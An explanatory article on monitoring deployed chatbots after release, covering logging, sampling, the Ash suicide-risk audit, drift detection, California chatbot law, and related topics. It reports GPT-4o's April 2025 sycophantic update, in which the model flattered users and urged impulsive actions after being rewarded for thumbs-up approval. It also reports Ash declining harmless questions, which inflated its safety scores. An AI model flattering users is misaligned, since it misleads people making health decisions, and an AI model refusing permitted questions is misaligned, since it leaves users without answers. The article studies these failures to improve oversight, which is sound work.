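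Operators can return approved answers to high-stakes questions and generate replies to the rest. Stanley and Lettie also suggest having a language model draft many versions of an answer for staff to approve before release. Users would then get only reviewed replies, but an unexpected message may still get an approved answer to a different question.

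## Monitoring conversations after release

The eating-disorder association NEDA took down the chatbot Tessa after a user published the diet advice it gave. An operator that regularly reads a sample of its chatbot's conversations may find such a failure before a user has to report it. The operator also learns what people actually write, which no test before release can show. The software logs conversations, staff draw a sample, a program sorts it, experts read the doubtful cases, and engineers correct the faults and test again.

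### What to log

To reproduce a failure, staff need more than the user's message and the reply, because much of the prompt comes from elsewhere.

| Item to record | What staff can find out with it |
| --- | --- |
| Full prompt, including instructions and stored facts about the user | Whether the bad reply comes back when they run it again |
| Passages that the search step retrieved | Whether the search missed a page or the model misstated it |
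| Model version and system fingerprint | Whether the supplier had changed something |
| Temperature, seed and reasoning effort, where available | Whether they are rerunning the prompt under the same conditions |
| Classifier scores and each safeguard's decision | Which safeguard missed the case |
| Rejected drafts, and the text the user saw | How often the model fails before any check steps in |

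Staff who have the full prompt can run it 100 times. If the bad reply appears 30 times, many other users have probably received it too. If it never appears, either the prompt produces it less than about 3 percent of the time or something has changed since the original conversation. The recorded model version helps staff tell which, although they cannot rerun a version that the supplier has retired.

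Logging rejected drafts can reveal that a model is getting worse even when a check blocks most of its bad replies. Suppose the share of bad drafts rises from 2 to 10 percent and the check still catches nine in ten of them. Five times as many bad replies would reach users, but they would still be only about 1 percent of the replies users see, so the change would be hard to notice in a log that left out rejected drafts.

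*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals log their use of language models in a standard format. Several institutions could then compare errors without sharing their data or models.

### Random and flagged samples

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it contains very few of the conversations where a failure would do the most harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for ChatGPT from October 2025.

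| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warns that all these figures may change significantly as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of such rare events.

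ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 0.15 percent of them would be 750,000 people. Yet a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about five with signs of suicidal thoughts, and staff would have to read about 200,000 messages to find 100.

Operators therefore also sample from conversations flagged by a classifier, a judge model or a user's complaint. To estimate the overall failure rate, they have to weight each sample by the size of the group it came from. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a week and the software flags 1,000 of them.

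| | Conversations | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 500 | 1 | 198 |
| All | 100,000 | 700 | 11 | 248 |

Ten of the eleven failures that staff found were in flagged conversations, but unflagged conversations account for about four-fifths of the estimated total. That share is very uncertain because it rests on the one failure found in an unflagged conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the unflagged group runs from about 5 failures to about 1,100.

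### Triage and expert review

People can't read every conversation, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend two levels of review. Judge models and other automatic measures screen conversations often and cheaply, and people read the ones these measures flag. Experts also have to check the judge models' ratings regularly against their own.

Because dangerous conversations are so rare, a useful screen will also send them many harmless ones, as OpenAI acknowledges of its own detection system.

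Experts also disagree with each other; the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people should therefore read each serious case separately, and a third should decide when they differ. Kellogg and colleagues also warn that people may miss errors because they rely too much on automation. Staff could guard against this by mixing some unflagged conversations in with the flagged ones, without labeling either.

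### The Ash audit

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues published such a review of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two safety systems. One is the conversational model itself, which the company trained on de-identified psychotherapy data and experts' annotations. When the model recognises a risk, it should refer the user to a crisis line.

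The other is a separate classifier that reads the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. A first model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then filters out false alarms. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. The app also monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns.

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share de-identified transcripts. A judge model, which they calibrated against psychologists' ratings, checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists then read every conversation the judge flagged and the classifier missed, and a third settled disagreements.

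| | September | December | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also detected | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
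| Nobody had given crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. One user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the end of a conversation. Another promised the chatbot that they would contact someone, but got no hotline number until two conversations later. The third had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days afterwards. This user wrote in feedback that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash. The researchers regard the three as edge cases, although all meet the study's definition of a failure.

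The headline failure rate of 0.38 percent is 3 of the 800 flagged conversations, which is too low because 264 of the 800 involved no risk. The study's methods section defines the rate as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed, which would be 3 of 80, or 3.75 percent. But that overstates the failure rate for Ash as a whole, because those 80 are only the cases that the classifier had missed. The psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. If all 456 were real cases, the rate would be 3 in 536, or about 0.6 percent.

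On the same assumption, the classifier caught 85 percent of the real cases among the flagged conversations. This is the highest possible share, since any false alarm among the 456 would lower it.

The conversational model responded appropriately to most of the messages the classifier missed, perhaps because it works differently. One user had explained a private code that used shapes, symbols and colours to indicate self-harm and how imminent it was. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react, but the conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

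The drop from three failures in the September batch to none in December may not mean that Ash improved. If the risk of failure had been the same for all 80 confirmed cases, all three failures would have fallen in September by chance about 17 percent of the time. The researchers had also changed the flagging rule, so in December psychologists never saw conversations that the judge flagged in only one or two runs. The new rule greatly reduced the reading, raising the share of real cases among the conversations psychologists read from 16 to 51 percent. But it may also have excluded the subtlest cases, where failures seem most likely.

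The users who agreed to share transcripts may differ from those who didn't. The audit also measured only whether crisis resources appeared, not other dangers such as a chatbot reinforcing delusions. Outsiders can't repeat the audit because the transcripts are private.

### Conversations that nobody read

The judge did not flag the other 19,200 conversations, and nobody read any of them. Suppose reviewers had read 500 of these at random and found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. By the rule of three, up to 3/500, or 0.6 percent, of the unflagged conversations could still contain them:

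0.006 × 19,200 ≈ 115

So even if a check finds no cases, the unflagged conversations could contain more missed cases than the 80 that the psychologists confirmed. To bring the upper limit on missed cases down to 50, reviewers would have to read about 1,150 conversations without finding a case.

Many of the people in such conversations may still have got help from the chatbot, as 77 of the 80 did. But a conversation too subtle for the judge may also be too subtle for the chatbot, so the share who got help might be lower. Reviewers with little time could start with the December conversations that the judge flagged once or twice, then read a random sample of the rest.

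### How Ash did on benchmarks

Stamatis and colleagues also ran published safety tests on Ash's conversational model, without the classifier, and on three OpenAI models through the API. One test used the 30 suicide-related questions from McBain and colleagues' 2025 study. Another used 30 prompts that ask for harmful content about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The researchers ran every prompt 100 times.

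| | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct replies, all suicide-related questions | 11.3% | 54.4% | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| Direct replies, very-low-risk questions only | 5.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful replies, self-harm and suicide | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Harmful replies, eating disorders | 8.4% | 18% | 58% | 54% |
| Harmful replies, substance use | 9.9% | 31% | 54% | 45% |

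The study's abstract describes Ash's low rate of direct replies as a low rate of harmful content. But Ash also rarely replied directly to harmless questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, so part of its score comes from declining to answer. The results for harmful replies are better evidence, but they varied with context. When a follow-up message gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request, Ash's rate of harmful replies about self-harm and suicide rose from 0.4 to 10 percent, close to GPT-5's 13 percent.

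On two further tests, all the current models had nearly perfect scores, so those tests can no longer show which is safer.

### Correction and retesting

Once reviewers have confirmed a failure, engineers have to find its cause. Kellogg and colleagues advise trying simpler remedies, such as rewording the operator's instructions or repairing the document collection, before changing the model. If the problem is how people use the chatbot, a clearer interface or better staff training may help more. They also want organisations to name in advance who is responsible for the diagnosis and who can take the system offline. They suggest regular practice without AI, because taking the system offline is difficult in a hospital whose staff are out of practice at doing the work themselves.

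For a dangerous topic, the operator can return a fixed, approved answer while the engineers work on a fix. The engineers then rerun the failed prompt, along with several rewordings. If the old version failed only occasionally, a few passes don't show that the fix worked, so they may need hundreds of runs.

The engineers should also rerun all their older tests, since a correction can cause new faults. Lyu and colleagues' revised rules, for example, blocked far more harmless replies than the first version did. The engineers then add the failed prompt to the permanent test set. But if they keep adjusting the instructions until that prompt passes, the pass is only weak evidence that the chatbot handles similar prompts well, so some rewordings of the prompt should stay hidden from them until the adjustments are finished.

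### Detecting drift

A chatbot may perform worse after release because of drift, a change over time in what users write or in how the chatbot behaves. Operators can check for changes in the chatbot's behavior by regularly asking it the same questions through the same interface that users have. Since the questions stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the model, the operator's settings, the document collection or the grading. NEDA might have noticed Tessa's new abilities if it had asked the chatbot about weight loss every week after the 2022 upgrade.

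One bad reply is not enough to show drift. If a question has a 2 percent chance of failure and the software runs it 20 times a night, at least one failure will appear on about a third of nights. Four failures in one night would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 nights. But an operator that runs 50 such questions would see this by chance about once a month, so it should repeat the test before acting.

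An operator can detect changes in what users write by tracking the share of conversations on each topic and the share that the classifier flags. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week and the classifier usually flags 50. If nothing changed, the number flagged would still fall between about 36 and 64 in roughly 95 percent of weeks. An operator that watched 20 separate measures with limits this narrow would get about one false alarm a week. Wider limits, such as 29 and 71, would make false alarms rare, but the operator would take longer to notice smaller changes.

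A higher flag rate can also mean that someone has updated the classifier. Staff can rule this out by regularly running the classifier on a fixed set of labelled messages. Kellogg and colleagues suggest also monitoring cost and response time. If replies suddenly take longer, the supplier may have changed the model, and an operator can notice the delay without reading any conversations.

Averages can obscure the users who matter most. Anthropic found that people's messages usually became more positive during supportive conversations with its model Claude, but that could be true even if a small minority were getting steadily worse.

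Operators can limit the damage from their own updates by releasing them in stages. At first, perhaps 1 percent of users, chosen at random, get the new version, and the rest get it only if the two groups' results are similar. A first stage of 10,000 conversations can reveal a fault that affects one conversation in 100, but it is too small to detect a doubling of a failure rate as low as 0.1 percent.

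### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial with a small group of users also fails if it measures the wrong thing. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

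The update's scores on OpenAI's test sets had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it first had seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

User approval was a poor measure of the model's sycophancy, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. The company had also begun to use that approval in training, rewarding the model for replies that got a thumbs-up. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

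The release was complete on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend, staff watched early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. They changed the model's instructions late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring revealed the problem within days, but a chatbot with 500 million weekly users can expose a great many people to a problem in that time, and some of them will have been making decisions about their health or safety.

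OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. An operator that had built a product on ChatGPT's current model would have had no warning. It could have detected the change only with its own fixed questions, and only if they included the right ones, such as a message from an angry user who wants support for a rash decision.

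### Capability-based monitoring

When an organisation uses a model for many tasks, each task may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the capability they rely on, such as summarising, translating, answering questions or refusing unsafe requests.

They compare general language models with older medical AI. A model that predicts sepsis, for instance, learns from the records of particular patients, and its predictions get worse as the patients change. Hospitals expect this decline and monitor each model for it. A general language model isn't trained for one task or one group of patients, so it may not decline in the same way. Its behavior may still change in ways that are hard to predict when it meets new prompts, new medical knowledge or a new group of users. Because many tasks use the same model, a weakness in one task is likely to affect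 others.

Their example is an imagined hospital that uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task. Staff have to look at the three tasks together to see that the errors happen when the input is too long. Shortening the input fixes all three.

Combining the counts makes an increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces two such errors a month and then produces five. For any one task, chance alone would produce five or more about 5 percent of the time, so staff might reasonably ignore the increase. But the combined total rises from six to 15, and chance would produce 15 or more only about 0.1 percent of the time.

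Combining results from several tasks can also hide a fault. If one task rises from two errors to six and the others stay at two, the total is ten. A total that high would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for six errors in the one task. Monitoring both the separate and combined figures therefore makes sense, especially for suicide risk, where one task may matter far more than the rest. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very risky uses will still need their own oversight.

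Their article proposes the method but reports no trial of it. They acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities yet and that many of the measures still depend on human review. A small operator with a single chatbot would gain less from the method, unless several operators pooled their results.

### The privacy cost

Monitoring works better at every step when more people read more conversations, but the conversations staff most need to read are also the most private. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. One reviewer on the team felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

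Removing names does not fully protect users' privacy. A message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a recent divorce may identify its writer to anyone who knows them. The full prompts that engineers need to reproduce a failure are even more revealing, because they can include facts from months of earlier conversations.

Asking for consent, as the Ash researchers did, respects users' wishes but makes the sample less representative. If people in crisis agree less often, the audit will miss more of the conversations that most need review. Monitoring without consent avoids this bias, but users who find out may stop confiding in the chatbot.

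Operators can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by having software screen conversations first, restricting who may open them, and deleting most full logs after a few weeks while keeping confirmed failures for longer. Deleting logs may make it impossible to reproduce a failure discovered months later. An operator can't tell how much its software misses without checking a random sample of unflagged conversations. A sample of a few hundred would intrude on few people.

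### What the law requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has regulated companion chatbots in the state since January 2026. The law covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service, such as an airline's refund chatbot, but it might well cover a general-purpose chatbot that people also use for company.

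An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information. The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users at risk. One refers 900 of them and 100 users who aren't at risk, while the other refers 500 of each. Both operators would report 1,000 referrals, although the second chatbot missed five times as many people at risk. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't require operators to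 report how many cases those methods miss.

Published protocols can also leave out error rates. Anthropic describes automated systems that look for signs of suicidal thoughts in its consumer app, including when a user asks on behalf of someone else, and says it regularly evaluates them. Readers would need the error rates to compare these systems with Ash's classifier.

In September 2026, California added stricter rules for minors, most of which start in July 2027. They are known as Adam's Law, after the 16-year-old who died in April 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot or an update that materially changes one. The operator itself decides whether an update is material, and the GPT-4o update shows that a company can wrongly expect a change to be subtle.

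Under California's chatbot law, when there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This is less strict than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. The operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it notifies a parent or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

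Alerts can also fail. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that ChatGPT's existing alerts had not worked. Operators can check for such failures by running test accounts and recording whether the alerts arrive.

Adam's Law comes closer than the earlier act to requiring proof that safeguards work. By January 2029, operators must have an independent audit documenting how they tested their protections for children, and repeat it every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers most makers of specialised mental-health chatbots. The public will see only a summary of each audit.

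Medical-device law is stricter about what happens after release. In both the EU and the US, manufacturers must follow up complaints about their devices and report deaths and serious injuries that the devices may have caused. But these duties generally apply only if the manufacturer intends the product for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, and most US mental-health apps are marketed as wellness products.
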